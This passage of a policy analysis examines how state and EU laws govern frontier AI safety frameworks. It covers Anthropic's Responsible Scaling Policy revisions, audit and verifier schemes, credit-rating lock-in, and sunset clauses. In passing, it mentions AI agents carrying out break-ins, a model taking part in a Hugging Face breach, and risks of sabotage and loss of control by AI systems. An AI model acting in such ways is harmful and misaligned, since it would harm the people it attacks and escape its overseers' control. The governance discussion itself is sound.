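| Skips the test but announces that it took place | Yes, because it also made a false statement about its compliance |
| Cuts the promise from 20 days to 5, and publishes the change and its reasons on time | Probably not |
| Decides on mixed evidence that the model is only tier 2 | Only with proof that it departed from its own method or misled the public |
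| Never promised an outside test | No, as long as its framework explains how it uses outside evaluators |

In the third case, SB 53 requires the company to give a justification, but the justification doesn't have to be good. If the company changed its promise on 1 July, the public might not find out until 31 July, three weeks after the release. The law is unclear on whether the old version binds the company until it publishes the new one.

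The fourth case would be hard to prove. Capability tests often give mixed results, and SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general would probably need internal documents showing that the company's staff thought the model was tier 3.

Even a clear violation costs a company little. The maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that needs a framework. Because only the promises in a framework are enforceable, each specific promise gives the company another way to break the law. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to use vague terms like "appropriate testing" instead of specific ones like "20 days".

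Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that no law requires a framework to be adequate. The EU is a partial exception because it separately requires companies to mitigate systemic risks. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also agree to send the AI Office an unredacted copy of each new version of their framework within five business days. European officials can therefore see a change quickly and object to its substance.

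### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test case because it was the first framework and the company keeps a public log of changes to it. Anthropic published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

Some early changes were clearly practical. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six because the shorter deadline had led to rushed work. Others were more convenient for the company. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing its first model with level 3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting round a model's restrictions. That is plausible, but Anthropic had still weakened the standard just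 before it had to meet it. SB 53 was not yet law, but it would have allowed this as long as Anthropic explained the change.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), dated 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, provides the most useful comparison with the older versions.

The biggest loss was the implied commitment to pause. Anthropic removed its description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That commitment had always had an exception, which in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Under the second version, Anthropic could do so if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

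Anthropic also stopped specifying safety levels beyond the next one. It had never clearly defined level 4, but had associated it with security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. In version 3.0, that standard became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation, along with references to cyber operations, which had never been a full category.

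Anthropic kept its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, its internal compliance officer, its anonymous channel for staff complaints, and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures.

It added two kinds of document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including internal ones significantly riskier than those already covered. It must also explain why the company thinks going ahead is justified. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable and does not treat as binding. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways past Anthropic's biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that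 the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, as it does for most of the Roadmap.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company will still delay development in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, but Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither applies in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is the most likely situation.

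### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewrite. He defends it at length in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Karnofsky argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. The next thresholds would have required security against state-backed thieves, and he saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had crossed one of those thresholds could have severely damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed them, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

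He also thinks rigid commitments are harder to get right than he once believed. Anthropic put a lot of effort into preventing the theft of model weights because its policy required it, and he worries that more ordinary security work suffered. But he credits the same policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons. That took cooperation from many departments, which he believes wouldn't have happened without something like the policy. He thinks this target worked because it was difficult but possible.

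His most important argument is about what he calls the "grey zone", where a company cannot show whether a risk is low or high. More than nine months after Anthropic added its level 3 safeguards as a precaution, and despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. Anthropic adds that laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The 2023 design assumed that crossing a threshold would be clear enough that it could persuade other companies and governments to act. If the evidence is ambiguous for years, a company that pauses alone may just look alarmist.

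These are good arguments against a promise that one company makes by itself, but they are weaker against a law. The fear of falling behind would mostly disappear if every developer had to stop at the same point. The pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments arose because Anthropic interpreted the tests and would also face the consequences of a bad result. Anthropic removed many of those consequences, but a legislature could instead give the decision to somebody else. Version 3.4 likewise says that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

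An outside judge would still face unclear evidence, so the law would need a rule for those cases. An ambiguous result would stop a release if the developer had to show that the model is safe, but not if the state had to show that it is dangerous. Karnofsky would put the burden of proof on developers, roughly as drug regulation does, if there were enough political support. SB 53 puts it on neither side, because developers don't have to convince anyone outside the company.

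### Were these broken promises?

Some critics focused less on whether the new policy was better than on what Anthropic had led people to believe about the old one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had presented the policy as an explicit commitment and invited him to hold the company to it. He said that Karnofsky himself, however, had been clear and consistent.

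The policy had always included the exception for competitors in a footnote, but that is a weak defence if employees were describing the policy as a firm commitment. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave people the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct it.

Their first reaction to version 3.0 was fairly negative but improved as they studied the text. They reasoned that if Anthropic couldn't meet its own standard, it would have to pause and fall behind, keep the promise and then invoke the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last. They also valued the Risk Reports because no other leading developer explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. But they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added openness, and they thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum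 number of safety staff.

Williams and Freund also welcomed Anthropic's continued experimentation. They don't expect today's frameworks to remain suitable, and they warn that the industry "shouldn't settle prematurely on a specific approach". The warning applies even more to legislatures, which revise their decisions more slowly. It is compatible with the critics' view, because a company can be right to abandon a bad promise and still have misled the people who believed it.

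SB 53 would not have helped those people much. If the pause commitment had been in Anthropic's legal framework, the law would have required the company to publish the new text and a justification, which Anthropic did anyway.

### A threshold that kept moving

The policy's threshold for automated AI research shows how much can depend on the developer's judgement.

| Date | What Anthropic decided |
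|---|---|
| March 2025 | A model crosses the first research threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic must then write a case explaining how it has dealt with the risks |
| 10 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't cross it, but ruling this out is becoming more difficult and more subjective |
| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 replaces it with a higher threshold: a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one |
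| 2 April 2026 | Progress means progress in what AI can do, not in how productive researchers are |
| 8 July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if it would have been much slower without AI |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic has met the threshold |

The new threshold is hard to reach. In version 3.4's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, which multiplies effective compute by 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which multiplies effective compute by 9 × 9, or 81. A company whose AI tools doubled every researcher's output might fall far short of that.

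Anthropic gave a reason for each revision and admits that the idea has been hard to define. But it replaced a threshold two weeks after saying it could barely rule out having crossed it. The timing looks bad, though Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year.

Events in November support his claim that lighter consequences make honesty easier. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic amended its IPO prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amendment as saying that the company had met its research threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had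 observed in current ones.

A finding like that could have forced a pause under the old policy, but under the new one it mainly meant more security work, more monitoring and an outside review. Securities law may partly explain Anthropic's candour, since a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face expensive lawsuits.

METR's access went well beyond what SB 53 requires, but readers could not check much of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

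On 30 November, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic slowed down anyway. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported a six-week delay to the next model and the transfer of more than 100 staff to safety work. News reports differed on what had stopped. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, called it a delay in training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Either way, the slowdown was voluntary, and Anthropic could choose when to end it.

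### Two documents for one company

None of those changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy had to go through SB 53's procedure, because Anthropic complies with the law through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It published that framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. Anthropic said the older policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considered best practice, even where that differed from legal requirements. OpenAI similarly separates its Preparedness Framework from its compliance document for California and the EU.

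| | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Meets SB 53 and other legal requirements | Voluntary |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Cyberattacks | Covered | No category |
| Sabotage and loss of control | Covered | Covered, mainly as sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets |
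| Automated AI research | Not among the risks Anthropic listed when announcing it | Covered |
| How it grades models | Tiers of capability | A separate threshold for each risk, with no ladder of future safety levels |
| When the public sees a change | Within 30 days, under SB 53 | On or before the day it takes effect |

The tiers in Anthropic's compliance framework may show that the 2023–2024 design survived in a legal document after its inventor had moved on from it. They may also only reflect the date, because Anthropic wrote the framework two months before version 3.0, when its voluntary policy still had levels too. SB 53 requires thresholds but says only that these *may* have several tiers, so Anthropic could replace the tiers with something closer to its Risk Reports and publish its reasons.

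The list of risks is a clearer sign of the law's influence. The voluntary policy never treated cyberattacks as a full category, and it no longer includes nuclear risks. The compliance framework covers both because the statute names them, so Anthropic cannot simply remove them. The company might not have chosen this duty, but safety laws are meant to impose such duties. Given how many break-ins AI agents carried out in 2026, California was probably right to insist on including cyberattacks.

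SB 53 also did not prevent Anthropic from rewriting its main policy less than two months after the law took effect. Maintaining a second document costs little for a company of this size. On this evidence, the law has fixed some of the subject matter and the developer's role as judge, but has left the methods open.

Companies can also make their most important decisions under a voluntary policy, which the law doesn't cover. Anthropic dropped its pause, redefined its research threshold and then announced that it had met the threshold, all under its voluntary policy. When it published its compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". That is true of commitments in the compliance framework, but a company can leave its most ambitious ones out. If more companies do this, the state laws will drift, and the frameworks they require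 will have less and less to do with how developers make decisions.

California has some recourse, because SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements outside the framework the law requires. If Anthropic claimed to follow its voluntary policy but secretly ignored it, the attorney general would have a case. But this rule doesn't prohibit Anthropic from openly weakening the policy.

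### When current practice becomes the limit

Karnofsky also notes that the laws that grew out of the early frameworks consist in large part of a requirement to have such a policy, and that none comes close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. He thinks that in the present political climate it is much easier to require what developers already do than what none of them does yet. Officials want to know that a safety measure is feasible and won't slow the industry down much, and the simplest proof is that a company has already adopted it.

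This can benefit the public when a careful company tries a new practice, shows that it is affordable, and so gives legislators a reason to require it of everyone. But it also means that a law is unlikely to go much further than the most careful company, and that a company weakens the case for a rule when it abandons the practice. For example, a legislator who wanted a mandatory pause could have cited Anthropic's policy in 2025, but since February 2026 an opponent could cite Anthropic's explanation of why it dropped the idea.

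Existing frameworks leave much room for improvement. In December 2025, researchers scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises itself to manage them. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. Most scored close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and none reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

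The researchers also calculated that a company would score 52% if it copied the best practice among the twelve frameworks on every criterion. So even a law requiring all of those practices would get companies only about halfway to the researchers' standard. That standard is open to argument, since practices from older industries may not all suit AI. The scores also measure only what companies wrote down, and a company may be more careful than its documents suggest, but an attorney general enforcing SB 53 starts from the same documents.

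The state laws improve on the voluntary system in one respect. The researchers complained that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment without a record of changes and the reasons for them. SB 53 requires companies to give those reasons. Anthropic already published a log of its changes, so the rule matters more for companies that did not.

Anthropic has since asked for laws that go beyond its own practice. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers should answer to a government agency with the authority to act on their test results. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists automated AI research among the risks the proposal would cover, alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further in *We Must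 Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A limit on everyone would suit a company that had just delayed its own model, but these proposals also show that a company can help write the first design and later call for changes to it.

Legislators who find such an agency too ambitious could start with the Risk Reports. One large developer already publishes them, which weakens the usual objection that they aren't feasible. Californians would learn considerably more from a public report that covered internal models and explained why the company went ahead than from the confidential summaries that SB 53 requires. The developer would still make the judgment, but outsiders who disagreed could examine its reasoning.

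## Will auditors and standards bodies make the design harder to change?

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire outside auditors, and California is setting up two systems for deciding who may check AI models. Auditors could catch a developer that ignores its own safety framework. But they will be paid to audit these frameworks, which gives them a reason to resist any law that would replace the frameworks.

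### How a rule gains defenders

A policy in force changes who has a stake in politics and what those people want, an effect political scientists call policy feedback. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik asked why some American reforms last and others unravel after the legislators who passed them move on. He found that a reform tends to last if it breaks up the old interests and gets new ones to invest in the new arrangement.

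Congress deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hubs, cheaper competitors entered the market, and Congress abolished the agency that had set fares. Restoring regulation would have meant scrapping that investment. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, which lowered tax rates and closed loopholes, had no such protection, and no group organised to defend it. Within seven years, Congress had raised the top rate from 28% to 39.6%, and lobbyists were winning new tax breaks.

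An audit rule can attract the same kind of investment. People train for the work and firms sell it. Companies that have already paid to comply may also defend the rule, especially against a change that would help their rivals. Suppose preparing for audits costs a company 10, and a legislature considers a replacement rule that would cost any company 4. A start-up would save 6. An established developer has already spent the 10 and can't recover it. The change would make it pay another 4 and remove its advantage over the start-up, so it would have good reason to oppose the new rule.

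But Patashnik and the historian Julian Zelizer argued in 2013 that many reforms never gain loyal supporters, because of weak design, bad timing or a lack of institutional support.

### Credit ratings in American law

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, wanted a simple way to decide how much capital brokers should hold against their bonds. It let them hold less against bonds with good ratings from at least two "nationally recognized" agencies. SEC staff decided which agencies counted, and began with Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch.

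Other rule-makers adopted credit ratings so they wouldn't have to judge bonds themselves. Congress used ratings in a 1984 law on mortgage securities, and in 1991 the SEC used them to limit what money-market funds could buy. By 2002, Senate staff had found references to ratings in at least eight federal statutes and dozens of regulations.

Each reference made an approved rating more valuable, whether or not it was accurate, because investors needed it to satisfy their own regulators. The law professor Frank Partnoy argued that the agencies were in effect selling regulatory licences. New agencies had trouble getting approved because SEC staff looked for agencies that the market already used widely. The SEC approved a few more, but mergers had reduced the number to the original three by the end of 2000.

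The agencies then made conspicuous mistakes. All three rated Enron's debt as investment grade until four days before the company went bankrupt in 2001. Moody's gave its top grade to thousands of mortgage securities in 2006 and eventually downgraded 83% of them, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis.

The SEC had asked in 2003 whether it should stop using ratings, and it proposed removing many of the references in 2008. Fund companies, which had built their procedures around ratings, were among those who objected. Congress overruled them in July 2010 with Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, which gave federal agencies a year to review their rules and ordered them to replace every reference to ratings with another standard.

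| Date | Where regulators removed ratings |
|---|---|
| July 2011 | SEC tests for simplified registration of bond offerings |
| June 2012 | Rules on which bonds national banks may buy |
| July 2013 | Capital rules for banks |
| December 2013 | The 1975 capital rule for brokers |
| September 2015 | Rules for money-market funds |
| June 2023 | Regulation M, which restricts trading around new offerings |

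Even with a direct order from Congress, removing ratings from the rules took almost thirteen years, partly because regulators struggled to find a substitute. A rating is a single grade that anyone can look up. The new rules mostly require a bank or fund to judge the risk itself, though it can still consult ratings.

Reliance on ratings fell much less than the number of references to them. The economists Ramin Baghai, Bo Becker and Stefan Pitschner found that most bond funds' investment rules still used ratings to limit what managers could buy, and that this use had not declined since the crisis. Moody's earned about $1.5 billion from ratings in 2010 and about $3.8 billion in 2024, although companies were also borrowing more. When the Federal Reserve offered to buy corporate bonds during the pandemic in 2020, it used the agencies' ratings to decide which companies were eligible.

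State insurance regulators, who were not subject to section 939A, acted much faster on residential mortgage securities. In 2009 they stopped using ratings for these securities and hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate losses instead. Becker and Marcus Opp calculated that by 2012 insurers needed about $4 billion of capital against mortgage securities, compared with about $19 billion under the old system. The much lower capital requirement gave insurers little reason to defend ratings.

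Ratings only partly meet the three-part test for lock-in. Earlier choices created switching costs that slowed the change. But regulators never found a clearly better measure, and investors had used ratings for decades before 1975, so much of the reliance on them would probably exist without any law.

### How audits left the bills and came back

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both lost their audit requirements before becoming law, as MultiState notes, even though California's expert report had recommended third-party audits. An early version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Legislators removed this "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (*Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*, 2025). The RAISE Act, as introduced, would also have required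 auditors, who would have reported to the attorney general each year.

The same committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, lists other Californian proposals that lost their audit clauses, including one on companion chatbots and one on AI in health care. It also quotes a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations, which called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. Their description was fair, but few people will train to audit frontier models until a law or a customer requires such audits.

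Illinois solved this by setting a date well in advance. Its audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Legislators had originally chosen 2027. According to Rewind 93.5, the amendments that addressed Anthropic's concerns also clarified what qualifications auditors need, what the audit covers and how confidential information is protected. The state house then passed the bill 110 to 0, according to LegiScan. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill.

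Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains how the audits will work. The auditor needs access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but can't make the payment depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor reports any material departures from the law and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

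The statute requires "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on frameworks (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). So a company passes if it carries out every test it promised, even if the tests were poor.

California, by contrast, set rules for auditors before requiring any frontier developer to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. OpenAI supported both, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

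SB 813 had changed a great deal by then, as the digests of earlier versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Under a 2025 version, the attorney general would have approved private certifiers, and courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A later version would have created a state commission to write safety standards, but legislators dropped both ideas.

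The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide who can become an independent verification organisation (IVO). Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods. The agency must review its criteria regularly and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. No developer has to hire an IVO, and the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the scheme as voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

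AB 1405 covers ordinary compliance auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the state must open a public registry by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with California's AI laws.

The trade association's objection was stronger against the version with a commission. The final laws do little to define a good safety test, so California can adopt better standards once they exist.

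### Who would have to rewrite what

If the states replaced developer-written frameworks with safety requirements that a public agency sets for each company as a whole, some organisations around AI safety would have much more to rewrite than others.

| Body | What it does | What it would have to rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Check that developers follow the framework rules | Most of their procedures; the rules on access and independence could stay |
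| California's IVOs | Assess risks using methods they propose themselves | Any methods built around single models; the state's criteria could mostly stay |
| California's auditor registry | Lists who may audit compliance with state AI law | Very little, since its definition covers whatever state law requires |
| Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 | Publishes shared guidance on frameworks and testing | Its guidance on capability thresholds |
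| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department | Tests models and writes voluntary guidance | Some tests, and perhaps its agreements with developers |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 | Sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work | Little, since it already covers the whole organisation and has no capability thresholds |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a European standards committee | Drafts standards for the EU's AI Act | Little for now, since it works mainly on high-risk uses such as screening job applicants |

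The Frontier Model Forum has influence even though it has no legal powers. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the Forum is an obvious place for the leading developers to reach a consensus. It can revise its guidance without a legislature, but only if competing companies agree.

Certification firms already sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so they have a commercial reason to defend that standard. They have little stake in the 2023–2024 design, though, because a company can earn the certificate without testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

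European standards could become the hardest to change because of a legal rule called the presumption of conformity. The AI Act states many of its requirements in general terms, and the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, to work out the details. JTC 21, their joint committee on AI, writes a draft, and national standards bodies vote on it. If the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. A company can use another method but must prove that it is good enough.

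Suppose following the standard costs a company 10. A better method would cost 7, but convincing regulators to accept it would cost another 5, for a total of 12. The company will follow the standard, and regulators will see little evidence that the other method works. The Commission can withdraw a standard that proves inadequate, but companies would then have no safe way to comply until a new one was ready, so both the Commission and the companies might prefer to keep a mediocre standard.

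This is still a prediction for frontier models, because no such standard exists for them yet. Under Article 55, only an official European standard brings the presumption, so following the EU's code of practice isn't enough. JTC 21's other work suggests one could take years. The Commission originally wanted the standards for high-risk uses by April 2025. The committee missed that date, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards weren't ready.

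### Early signs of entrenchment

Nobody has carried out an audit under the Illinois law yet, and California has not designated an IVO or registered an auditor, so there is no direct evidence that auditors will defend the present design. The evidence so far concerns how interest groups shaped the rules for auditors.

The legislation favors accountants. AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its reporting and independence requirements if they meet certain conditions, and it sends complaints about them to the existing accountancy board. SB 813 tells the state to follow existing professional audit standards where practicable. Legislators also relaxed AB 1405's limits on auditors joining companies they audit. An earlier version would have banned this for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only bans auditors from seeking a job at a company while they are working on its audit.

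Developers have also begun investing in compliance. Levi and colleagues expect them to use the time before 2028 to work out how to fit the Illinois audit into the programmes they have built for California and New York. Latham & Watkins suggests that firms experienced in cybersecurity audits could enter the new market, and warns that few auditors will be qualified at first. A shortage would make each auditor harder to disqualify, as happened with the three big credit rating agencies.

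However, auditors benefit from demand for audits, which doesn't depend on developers writing the frameworks. If a state set its own thresholds and required audits against them, auditors would probably get more work. They would have a much stronger reason to oppose government inspectors doing the audits instead. If policy feedback takes hold, it will probably protect private auditing more than the developer's right to set thresholds.

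The credit-rating case suggests that it also matters how many other rules come to depend on these auditors. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California's laws were a first step towards audit requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If other states, insurers and government buyers start to require an audit by a firm on California's list, the list will become much harder to change. At present, SB 813 treats an audit only as relevant evidence in a lawsuit, not as conclusive proof.

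### Could verifiers make change easier?

Outside verifiers might also make the design easier to change by giving legislators evidence they now lack. An auditor with access to internal records could discover that two companies had classified similar models differently, or that an expensive test had never affected a decision. The Illinois audits will produce some of this evidence, but the auditors don't have to judge whether a framework is good enough. The Great American AI Act would require licensed verifiers to assess that as well.

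Verifiers can also compete by using different methods. One California IVO might focus on testing models for dangerous abilities, while another examines a company's security and staffing. Each must send the legislature a yearly summary of its standards and methods, so legislators could compare them. But developers can ignore all the IVOs or choose the least demanding one.

Verifiers also need money and access. SB 813 lets a company pay its own IVO at market rates. According to an article reproduced in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, METR investigated the Hugging Face breach with about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A nonprofit that charges no fee can still depend heavily on the company it is investigating. The Assembly committee quotes an Anthropic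 proposal to pay evaluators with government money or from a common fund, which would reduce this dependence.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, proposes a system built around competition. She objects that governments have left AI companies and industry-led standards bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. In what she calls a regulatory market, the government would set the required outcome, such as that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to develop a biological weapon than it already is with other tools. Licensed private regulators would then write the tests and rules needed to achieve this, and every developer would have to sign up with one of them. The government could suspend a regulator's licence if its methods failed to deliver the outcome.

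Competition among private regulators would make it easier to replace an outdated test. A regulator could adopt a better one without waiting for a legislature, and developers could switch to a regulator whose methods were cheaper or better.

Companies could also switch to a more lenient regulator. Hadfield replies that a regulator that loses its licence loses all its customers, and that public regulators are vulnerable to industry pressure too. The rating agencies are an awkward precedent, since they were private firms with official approval, bond issuers paid them, and the big three kept their approval through the financial crisis. But Hadfield's regulators would have to show results, whereas the SEC had never set outcomes for the rating agencies to meet, and a 2006 law even barred it from regulating their methods.

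Results are much harder to measure for catastrophic risks than for bonds. Bonds default often enough for anyone to check a rating agency's record, but nobody can use past attacks to calculate how much a new model raises the chance of a biological attack. The government would have to judge private regulators mainly by the quality of their tests, which requires much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to let it do without. The scheme also needs several regulators, so that developers have an alternative if the government suspends one. Hadfield's own comparison shows that competition may not develop. A 1938 law allowed for more than one private body to regulate American brokers, but today one organisation, FINRA, has a monopoly.

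*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary alternative. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified developer's model could not sue the developer for damages. Ball wants several certifiers with different approaches and doesn't say which approach is best. A developer that found certification outdated could give it up and accept normal liability.

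The 2025 version of SB 813 was similar but offered weaker legal protection, because a victim could still try to prove carelessness. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill.

One objection is that victims would lose a way to get compensation, while developers would look for the most lenient certifier. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against lenient certification. But protection from lawsuits would also make the system harder to change, because developers that had planned their business around that protection would fight any later law that replaced the certifiers with a public agency. When California's legislators removed the protection from SB 813, they gave developers less reason to use IVOs but made the system easier to change.

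## Can sunset and revision clauses keep the rules open?

Once companies and auditors have invested in the present design, they will have reasons to defend it. Legislators can try to limit this by including in the law a date or a method for reconsidering it. A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A revision clause requires or permits an update but keeps the law in force. California, New York, Illinois and the EU all chose revision clauses, and none of their AI laws has an expiry date.

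### What happens if nobody acts

| Type of clause | Who has to act | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The legislature, and usually a governor or president | The law ends |
| Scheduled review | An agency, which writes a report, and then the legislature | The law stays the same |
| Delegated power | An agency, which changes a threshold or adds a duty by regulation | The old threshold or duty stays |
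| Reference to a standard "as amended" | The organisation that writes the standard | The law keeps pointing to the latest version, however old |
| Equivalence clause | Officials, who recognise another government's rules, and companies, which choose to follow them | Companies keep following the original law |

Colorado's 2024 AI Act directed companies to consider "the latest version" of a federal risk management framework, so federal officials could change the guidance without any action by Colorado's legislature.

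Busy legislatures mostly leave old laws alone, so it matters whether a law expires or continues by default. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that this default is the only difference between temporary and permanent laws, but that the difference is large because passing any law takes so much effort.

Suppose a legislature has a 10% chance of reopening its AI law in any given year. The chance that the law is untouched after five years is 0.9⁵, or 59%. After ten years it is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Now suppose a yearly report from an agency raises the chance of reopening to 20%. The chance that the law is untouched then falls to 33% after five years and 11% after ten.

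A sunset clause guarantees that legislators will have to decide whether to keep a law, but it also puts the law's protections at risk. If it expires every five years and each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, the chance that the law survives two renewals is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

| Arrangement | Chance that legislators reopen the law within ten years | Chance that it lapses within ten years because a renewal fails |
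|---|---|---|
| Permanent law | 65% | None |
| Permanent law with a useful yearly report | 89% | None |
| Law that expires every five years | 100% | 19% |

These figures are illustrative. A disaster would raise the chance that legislators reopen a law, and entrenched interests would lower it. Legislators who reopen a law may change only a deadline or a fine. If half of all reopenings leave the basic design unchanged, a permanent law has a 60% chance of keeping that design for ten years.

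An expiry date also lets the president or a single house of Congress end a law by refusing to renew it. Without an expiry date, either can keep the law in force by blocking its repeal. Elbridge Gerry gave that reason in the first US Congress for supporting the expiry date that James Madison wanted on an import tax.

### What happened to laws with expiry dates

Colorado adopted the first modern state sunset law in 1976, and most other states followed. These laws typically schedule agencies and licensing boards for review every four to twelve years, and an agency or board closes unless the legislature votes to keep it.

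Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, counted the results of 505 recent reviews in eleven states. Legislatures ended 104 (21%) of the boards or laws under review. Ohio accounted for 79 of these, mostly because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. In the other ten states the share was about 11%, and four of those states ended none.

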